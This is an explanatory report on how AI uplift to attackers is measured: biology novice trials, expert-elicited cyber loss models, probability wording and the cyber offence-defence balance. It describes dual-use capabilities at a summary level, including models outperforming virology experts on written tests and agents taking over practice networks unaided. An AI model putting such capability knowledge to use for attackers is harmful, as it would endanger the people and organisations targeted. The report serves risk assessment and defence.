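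Zhang's profiles grade an attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. One example is a radicalised graduate researcher who acts alone and has access to a shared university laboratory, under $1,000 and several months. Another is a criminal group of five that wants a return within a week. The group has better AI skills and more money than the researcher but knows little about its targets. Testing whether AI can fill gaps in knowledge would suit an assessment of the criminal group. The researcher already has the knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether AI helps trained biologists to plan and organise their work.

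Grading attackers consistently is difficult. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots. That fits the lowest grade on his scale, but he gives the researcher the second-lowest, which is meant for people who run their own models. He also describes the criminals' AI skills as intermediate but gives them the grade above "intermediate". The proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University, is still an improvement on phrases like "low-skilled", because readers can see the grades and dispute them.

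### Helping a person or acting alone

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists a human attacker from AI that carries out an attack from start to finish. Each assisted attack still takes up somebody's time, whereas the number of fully autonomous attacks depends mainly on how much computing the attacker can pay for.

AI can change the threat of cyberattacks well before it is fully autonomous. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that early evaluations focused too much on whether a model could complete a whole intrusion, which obscured progress on the steps that require rare expertise. Many organisations depend on that expertise staying rare. Expert attackers may ignore a software company with 50 employees, for instance, only because they have more valuable targets. If AI does the difficult steps cheaply, a person can direct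 the rest, and such a company becomes worth attacking. The argument is sound for intrusion, but attackers who want money also need a safe way to collect it, which cheaper intrusion doesn't provide.

Assumptions about autonomy can also become outdated quickly. In tests that ended in January 2026, Liu and colleagues found that models consistently failed hacking puzzles that required long planning. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing AISI's Zero Energy range without human help.

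How much an AI model can help a person is harder to measure than what it can do alone. Liu and colleagues used puzzles that AI agents solved alone as a proxy for this help. Such a test shows the model's skill, but not whether a person can use it. To find that out, researchers must give the same task to people with and without AI and compare the results, as they have done on a large scale in biology.

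### Biology on paper

A biological attack would require physical work as well as information, so it is a good case for testing whether a model's written skill leads to harm. In 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems from virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the questions that don't involve images.

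That baseline sounds low partly because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that a person must select every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed on at most one question in 16. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or use AI. The evaluator METR (2026) points out that the experts answered questions in their own specialities. This makes the strong result of OpenAI's o3 against them more impressive. Expert-level scores no longer require a restricted model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open-source model roughly matched the experts, and that other open-source models did as well or better.

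Zhang, Knight and colleagues also tested whether novices could use this skill. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat the experts on three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The effect is large, but ten participants did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other people.

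A trial at Amazon found that AI helped much less when people had to produce a complete plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited training planned attacks on paper, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The specialists rated the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as expert-level or better, yet the trial found a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biology. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model. As with the flawless message in the fraud, expert instructions may not have improved the part that was holding the plan back. The trial counted an improvement as material only if it was large and statistically significant both for people starting from nothing and for people revising an earlier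 plan, so AI may still have had some effect in biology.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with physical laboratory work took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus, in a fully equipped laboratory and without human guidance.

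Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show much. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people, helping them substantially, or anything in between, but not with the fourfold gain that novices had made on written problems.

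The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

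### Whether written skill carries over

The argument that the gap between written and physical skill will last rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a Los Alamos pilot with laboratory novices, treats skill, more than knowledge, as the usual barrier. Much in the larger trial fits this view. Both groups called YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to move one's hands. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. A novice may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong, or not know what to ask next. Real attackers would face further obstacles, since the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process.

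The same trial also provides the strongest opposing evidence. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection, because some routes to harm may need only basic laboratory skills.

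These explanations lead to different forecasts. If a lack of hands-on practice held the novices back, better models will help them only slowly, but if the cause was bad advice, a trial with 2026 models could have a very different result. The conversations show that bad advice was at least part of the problem, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. They do not show how many participants would have succeeded with good advice. Both arguments against the tacit-knowledge barrier come from SecureBio, so they are less independent than arguments from two separate groups would be.

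The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that experts could use it to enter neighbouring fields. A trained biologist may therefore need only the kind of help that AI gives best. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but they start much closer to being able to do harm.

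### Anthropic's precaution and the evidence in 2026

Anthropic had to act before most of this evidence existed. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model would do so. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials had found notable gains for novices planning to acquire such a weapon, which contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

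Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the Massachusetts laboratory. The trial there could not exclude a doubling of novices' success and did not test trained people, so its result does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. It also does not show that the safeguards prevented anything. Ruling out danger has since become harder. In February 2026, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

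AI working on its own has advanced further in biological design than in laboratory work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work alone, which would also let an expert try many more designs. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can plan experiments in simulations of real laboratories, the best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

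Automation may eventually make a user's practical skill matter less. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals, restock it and deal with some equipment failures. Someone with access to such a laboratory could rely on the skill of the people who run it, but a novice working alone would still need that skill.

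## Putting numbers and words on the risk

Tracing an attack chain shows a planner which step holds an attacker back, but not how much damage to expect in a year. The damage also depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries and how much harm a successful attack does. Nobody can measure these things for a capability that is not yet in use, so planners ask experts to estimate them. Planners can then state the result as a number or in words with an agreed meaning.

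### The loss formula

The usual formula multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

In this invented example, criminal gangs attack companies, and each attack has three steps:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% |
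| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | about $104 million |

The yearly loss grows about 5.2 times, although AI doesn't raise any single input by more than 60%. Attempts grow 2.4 times, from 100 to 240 a year, and the odds of success grow 2.16 times. More attempts alone would add $28 million to the yearly loss, and better odds alone would add $23 million. Together they add $84 million, because the extra attempts also have the better odds, so a planner can't estimate the two effects separately and add them.

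An expected loss is an average, so very different dangers can have the same one. Ten thefts a year of $2 million each give an expected loss of $20 million, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion disaster. A government may care much more about the disaster. California's law on catastrophic AI risk, for instance, counts property damage from a single incident, so Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, warn that a yearly total doesn't match the law's measure.

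### Filling in the formula

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated these factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. The team, led from the research organisation SaferAI, worked in six steps.

The team first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a small firm's invoice payments (OC1) to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing missile designs (OC5). The team favoured attacks that were already common, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

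Next they divided each scenario into the formula's four factors and split the probability of success into steps. They based the steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics.

The third step was to estimate a baseline without AI. One scenario is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, used against small firms. The team started from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 80 of those gangs go after small firms, that 32 of the 80 both steal and lock data, and that about 10 of the 32 get in through software vulnerabilities. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt has nine steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, which gives it a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. A successful attack costs the victim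 about $0.8 million. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Each step in cutting 700 down to 10 involves a guess, and the team's range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40. The team found one outside check on its figures. Scaled up to the whole trade, they imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But this checks only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage. Most of the rest is the cost of recovery.

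The fourth step was to find measures of AI ability that experts could connect to the factors. The team picked two benchmarks from more than 20 candidates: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. The team measured an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

The fifth step was expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements when data are missing. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part, covering only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For each factor, the experts imagined a gang whose AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert did this about 50 times. The experts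 then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again on their own. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI team's shorter account of the work. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model simulate the experts.

Finally, the team combined the estimates. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers, which keeps the uncertainty that a single best guess would leave out. The mean of the distribution can also differ from the best guess. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 gangs, but the distribution runs from 10 to 90. The team's formula for quantities of this kind, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, gives a mean of 30.

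They linked the distributions in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Entering a benchmark score changes the distribution of every factor that depends on it. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. It repeated this many thousands of times to produce a range of possible yearly losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks for this kind of problem.

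### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues estimated that losses with the AI of late 2025 would be higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. This proportion is a poor guide to cyberattacks in general, because the team had already left out scenarios where they expected AI to make no difference. Estimated losses rose most for phishing by amateurs. They fell for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage, where the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled operators. Part of this apparent fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the high values and lowered the average.

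No single factor explained the increases. When small-time criminals stole data using bought passwords, AI did not improve their odds of success, and the extra loss came largely from more attacks. In other scenarios, better odds or larger losses per attack mattered more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts thought attacking more often would raise the risk of being caught. The team also found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to switch from small firms to large ones.

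The ranges were very wide. For ransomware against small firms, the middle 90% of simulated annual losses ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold spread. With AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The most likely loss with 2025 AI was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline's $102 million, but the two figures were calculated differently, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, while the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses.

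The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. A probability can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline figure, which the expert had apparently overlooked, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

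### AI in place of experts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five stand-in experts, invented characters who included a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. This method would let assessors redo their estimates whenever a new model comes out. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose it as a general replacement for expert panels that take months to organise. They add that the recorded reasons and revisions let others inspect the basis for each estimate.

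On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the formula multiplies three quantities. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the expected loss would be 97% too low. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total loss was in some cases more than ten times the AI's estimate.

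The AI's answers also contained a logical error. Each question described an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one, so the estimated risk should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but sometimes it did. The five characters agreed with one another more than the humans had, but this is weak evidence because one model played them all. Nobody knows whether the human experts were closer to the truth. The comparison does show that the choice of estimator can change the answer tenfold, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on the estimator that gave the lower figures.

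### Where the method is weak

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that half of all companies have good security and half have poor. Two steps of an attack each work 10% of the time against the first group and 90% of the time against the second. Averaged over all companies, each step works half the time, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a poorly defended company, where the second step will probably work too. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of each step given success at the one before, although this is hard to estimate 50 times.

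The risk models treat the four main factors as independent, which is harder to defend. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more gangs will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on security. The models include neither reaction. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic argued that any one omission of this kind could massively change the total, and that it would be better to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. The SaferAI team accepted that the fixed behaviour of attackers and defenders was probably the biggest drawback, but doubted that a direct question would do better, since experts would have different scenarios in mind.

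The link from benchmark scores to attacks is weaker still. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the study's largest increase, for phishing, depends on scores for hacking puzzles. The team tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because Cybench has some encryption tasks. They also had to fit uneven abilities into a single ranking. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They treated it as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder.

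*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests replacing some of this judgement with data. Researchers would run trials that measure how much several AI models help people, then use regression to find which benchmark scores predict that help. They could then forecast how much a new model would help from its scores alone, and run a new trial if the forecast looked worrying. But a regression needs many such trials, and even the Massachusetts laboratory trial was too small to give a clear answer.

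For a capability not yet in use, the most serious difficulty is the baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the formula starts from zero, as FEMA's does, and the experts would have to supply absolute numbers without evidence to base them on. The method therefore works best for attacks that already happen and that AI might make more common.

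No one has yet compared the estimates with what happened next. Doing so will be difficult because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, incident reports rarely show whether AI caused a change. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the figures can help to rank risks. Ranking the steps within one scenario is safer than ranking scenarios against each other, because the steps share the same estimators and baseline, while the scenarios rely on nine baselines of different quality.

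### Why publish the numbers at all

The SaferAI team defends its use of explicit numbers by arguing that they show where experts disagree. In the ransomware workshop, some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs by supplying missing skills. Others replied that skill was not the main barrier, because ransomware operators admit only partners they trust, and one operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers can investigate which side is right, which they could not do if the experts had only argued over whether the risk was "high" or "severe".

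Nuclear power offers a precedent for publishing imperfect estimates. In 1975 US regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly disowned it in 1979. But it had found that much of the danger came from apparently minor faults, and that same year a chain of such faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The precedent does not show that cyber estimates will improve as reactor estimates did, because attackers, unlike reactor parts, may change their behaviour in response to a published estimate.

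### Estimates from 2026

The team's "current" setting is out of date. It represents AI that could solve about half of Cybench and find an eighth of BountyBench's flaws, whereas by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a protected practice network unaided. The setting for AI that has mastered both benchmarks is probably the better guide today, but it is the highest on the scale and the one the human experts were least certain about. The team says it is working on adding cyber ranges and incident records to its indicators.

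Anterola and colleagues have already used a range, AISI's The Last Ones, in their version of the loss formula. They also multiply the harm by a figure for how the developer releases the AI: 1 for a model open to the public, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model. For a capability that a developer is holding back, this multiplier may matter more than anything else in the formula, but it has the weakest evidence. All of their inputs are their own illustrative assumptions.

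In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked around the missing baseline by asking about a capability that did not yet exist. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The worst so far, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by their estimate. It relied on an exploit leaked from a US intelligence agency, of a kind that very few people can make. Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make such an exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the AI.

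Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways, by multiplying factors and by asking respondents for the total directly. Multiplying the factors gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. In the direct answers, the risk rose roughly three to five times. The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the danger but disagreed strongly about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it seems, because errors in the parts can cancel out and because all of them had read a draft of Halstead and Righetti's own analysis. The figures are good to an order of magnitude at best, as Halstead and Righetti also say, but that is enough to show that this capability would deserve its own test.

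### Words with fixed ranges

Intelligence agencies usually express likelihood in words. Ordinary words are a poor tool for this, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. British analysts therefore use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* sets out:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
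| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

An analyst who uses the yardstick has to replace "if the model leaked, criminals might use it", which can never turn out to be wrong, with a forecast that can, such as "criminals are highly likely to use it within a year". The NCSC words its forecasts about AI and cyberattacks this way. The UK Government also has analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability, so that readers can tell an attack judged unlikely on thin evidence from one judged unlikely after years of good reporting. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also tell analysts to separate judgements that draw on information from those that rest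 only on assumptions, as many judgements about unused capabilities will.

Fixed definitions work only if people keep to them. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used many phrases that weren't on the official lists, and used some listed phrases differently from how the lists advise. Readers have also tended to attach lower numbers to the words than the analysts who wrote them did. Printing the numerical range beside each word would help with both problems.

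### When to use which

The UK's national risk register uses both numbers and words. For accidents and severe weather, departments use data and models to estimate a percentage over five years. For terrorism and cyberattacks, they look only two years ahead and use the yardstick, weighing attackers' intent against their capability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. NIST's guide separates accidents from hostile acts in much the same way.

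Words are good for telling a reader roughly how worried to be about a single event, but bad for calculation. If three steps of an attack are each "likely", the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 17% to 42%, or from "highly unlikely" to a "realistic possibility". Words are also too coarse for rare disasters. A one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both "remote", although for the same damage the first has an expected loss 40,000 times as large.

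A planner choosing between defences needs numbers, even rough ones. In the invented example, a defence that cut the chance of one step from 60% to 30% would halve the loss in the scenario with AI, saving about $52 million a year if the gangs didn't adapt. If the defence cost $1 million a year, it would be worth buying even if the estimated saving were ten times too high. If it cost $40 million, none of these methods would be precise enough to settle the decision.

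Sometimes the evidence does not support even a rough number. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the loss formula to biological weapons and concluded that too little was known to set a threshold with it. An assessor in that position can still give a probability word with a low confidence rating and list the measurements needed to replace it with a number.

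## How the same capability affects attackers and defenders differently

Murray and colleagues held defenders' behaviour fixed in their loss estimates, although a company can use AI to find flaws in its own software, just as attackers can. Losses might hardly change if AI helped both sides equally, but it can help one side more because their tasks differ and a model may be good at some tasks and poor at others. An intruder needs only one way into one system, while a defender has to keep every system safe and running.

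Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states were to fight. On land, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender. Computer security has no such rule, partly because which side has the advantage depends on what is measured. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on security, and gangs spend $1 million a year attacking it and steal nothing. The gangs have the advantage if the balance is measured by spending, but the bank has it if the measure is damage.

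In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers whether AI would shift the advantage toward attackers or defenders, but leaves open which side has it today. The direction of the shift is the more useful question for planners, because their existing defences were designed for the old balance.

### Lohn's review

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have an advantage and nine that defenders do. He considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. He did not weigh the arguments against each other, so the equal numbers don't mean that the sides are evenly matched. His judgements came from structured brainstorming, and he calls them preliminary.

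The effect of AI depends on how far it advances, for which Lohn describes five levels:

- **Status quo:** AI speeds up skilled people but makes too many errors to work alone.
- **Reliable and independent:** AI does well-understood tasks without step-by-step supervision, so its users can run many copies at once.
- **Expert:** AI matches the best people, even at rare and creative tasks such as finding new kinds of vulnerability.
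- **Hard limits:** AI surpasses every human expert but still can't do what mathematics or physics rules out, such as guessing a long random password quickly.
- **Breaking limits:** AI overcomes even those limits. Lohn thinks this unlikely and leaves it out of his analysis.

His "status quo" is that of early 2025. He also points out that abilities can advance at different rates. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection, so a planner can't assign the whole model to one level.

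The effect also depends on who has the AI. Under controlled access, one or a few organisations keep the capability to themselves. Under limited control, a few companies sell it and can turn away customers or refuse requests, but have too many users to check everything. Once models proliferate, anyone can run them without others seeing what they are used for. In 2026, all three conditions exist, for different models. The most capable model does not always matter most. Lohn notes that a cheap model may win a contest decided by the number of attempts, and that a better model adds nothing to a task a worse one already does well enough.

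### What favours attackers

Attackers can keep trying until something works. If AI let an attacker make ten times as many attempts, the defender would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about a tenth of what it was to keep the overall risk the same. Extra attempts also carry risk for the attacker, because each failure may show the defender which tools and computers the attacker uses.

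An attacker might even win with the weaker AI. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that has blocked a million possible ways in, while the attacker's AI can find only a thousand. The attacker succeeds if just one of the thousand is missing from the million. The outcome therefore depends on how much the two systems' discoveries overlap. Nobody has measured this overlap between different models, though it would matter a great deal to defenders.

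Attackers can also tolerate errors. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, built an argument on this in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon thinks attacking suits AI because success is unmistakable. Either the exploit works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try, check the result and try again. A defender often has no such clear sign that a change has made the company safer.

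Defenders also have to make their changes on systems that people are using. A bad patch can cut off staff who work from home, and a new firewall rule can stop a company from taking orders. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. If a defender's AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it still breaks something every day, on average. An attacker's agent that fails 99.9% of the time could well be worth running.

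Chismon concludes that defenders are slowed down because a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back. Even if AI helps write the request, someone has to approve the budget for replacing an old server, agree a time for installing patches, or allow a firewall change when no one is sure what it will break.

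This argument is strong for changes to live systems and weaker for software still in development. A developer who has repaired a flaw can run the exploit again to see whether it still works, and the result is as clear as any the attacker gets. Organisations could also change their approval rules. Lohn suggests approving future versions of a product in advance and letting junior staff make urgent decisions. Under the NCSC's own framework, defenders judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one employee's laptop for ten minutes would pass most of these tests, but rewriting a hospital's firewall rules would not. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, though his agency is building an AI system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

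Attackers have some of the same problems. A state's hackers may need permission before they act, especially if a mistake could provoke retaliation. Criminals who rely on a foreign government's protection also have reason to avoid attacks that government wouldn't tolerate. Lohn expects AI to be poor at judging what another country would see as an escalation. That may make cautious states reluctant to let it attack unsupervised, but it restrains reckless attackers least.

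The cost of running AI may add to the attackers' advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power to run. If a thorough search for flaws cost $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would have to pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker could check just one for $1,000.

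Recent prices are less worrying for defenders. For instance, the typical cost of taking over AISI's Zero Energy range more than halved between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders can also share the expense, since the maker of a widely used program can repair a flaw once for all its customers. But until it does, an attacker who finds the flaw can use it against all of them.

### What favours defenders

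The maker of a program can search its human-readable source code for flaws before selling it. Attackers often have only the finished product and must work backwards from it. Defenders have a similar advantage inside their networks. In Lohn's example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software on its own powerful computers, while an intruder would risk detection by scanning it on the victim's machines or copying it elsewhere.

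This advantage has two large exceptions. First, anyone can study open-source software, and much commercial software contains open-source components. Second, most organisations buy their software. A hospital can set up a program but usually can't rewrite it, so it depends on the maker to use AI well.

Defenders also choose which machines on their network can communicate, who may use them and what to keep off the internet. They can limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping backups, paper records or manual controls. Large companies employ experts for this work, and Lohn thinks widely available expert-level AI could let every organisation protect itself about as well as they do. Small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer machines to protect.

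The most ambitious version of this idea is to remove flaws permanently. Mathematicians and engineers can prove that some software is free of specified kinds of flaws, and Lohn argues that even a superhuman AI could not break such software directly. It would have to attack an assumption behind the proof, such as that the hardware works correctly. If AI made such proofs much easier to produce, defenders could focus on protecting the assumptions. But the same automation could make organisations less resilient. If a self-driving vehicle has no steering wheel, for example, nobody can take over after an attack.

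Finally, defenders can watch for intruders. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behaviour, and a mistake at any of them could end the attack. Defenders can also slow an intruder down by locking an account after several wrong passwords, or by requiring a person's approval before a program encrypts thousands of files. Whether these measures are enough depends on whether AI speeds up detection more than it speeds up the intruder.

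Many defenders do not use this advantage. Rob Joyce, then head of offensive hacking at the US National Security Agency, said his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and guarded it. Small companies, unlike large ones, usually have no staff watching for alerts all night. AI could do this work for them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published with the NCSC, includes better threat detection among the main ways AI can help defenders. But an attacker may be able to deceive the AI, and Lohn notes that there have historically been more ways to fool more capable models.

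It is still unclear how well monitoring works against today's AI, because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely stealthier than GPT-5.6 Sol but much better at exploiting flaws. On this limited evidence, recent progress has weakened monitoring less than it has weakened defences that rely on flaws staying hidden.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

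An invented example shows how one improvement in AI can help one company and harm another. Let A be the number of flaws that an attacker finds in the software a company uses. Let d be the share of those flaws that the software's maker or another defender also finds, and q the share of the resulting fixes that the company installs. Then:

usable flaws = A × (1 − d × q)

Suppose an attacker finds 30 flaws and defenders find 90% of them. A company that installs every fix is left with 3 flaws the attacker can use. Both sides then get better AI, so the attacker finds 60 flaws and defenders find 99% of them. The same company is now left with 0.6 usable flaws on average, a fall of 80%.

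By contrast, a company that installs half of the fixes starts with 16.5 usable flaws and ends with about 30. It is worse off even though its software supplier has become better at finding flaws, because the attacker finds twice as many as before and the company leaves half of the fixes uninstalled. With these numbers, better AI helps only companies that install more than about 93% of fixes.

By the same formula, the slower company would gain more from installing more fixes than from finding more flaws. If defenders found every one of the 60 flaws, it would still have 30 usable ones, hardly any fewer than before. If it installed 60% of the fixes instead of 50%, it would have about 24. If only defenders had the better AI, so that the attacker still found 30 flaws and defenders found 99% of them, the slower company's total would fall slightly, from 16.5 to about 15, instead of rising to 30.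 The company that installs every fix would go from 3 to 0.3. Early access for defenders can therefore prevent a rise in usable flaws, but it greatly reduces them only where fixes reach the machines that need them.

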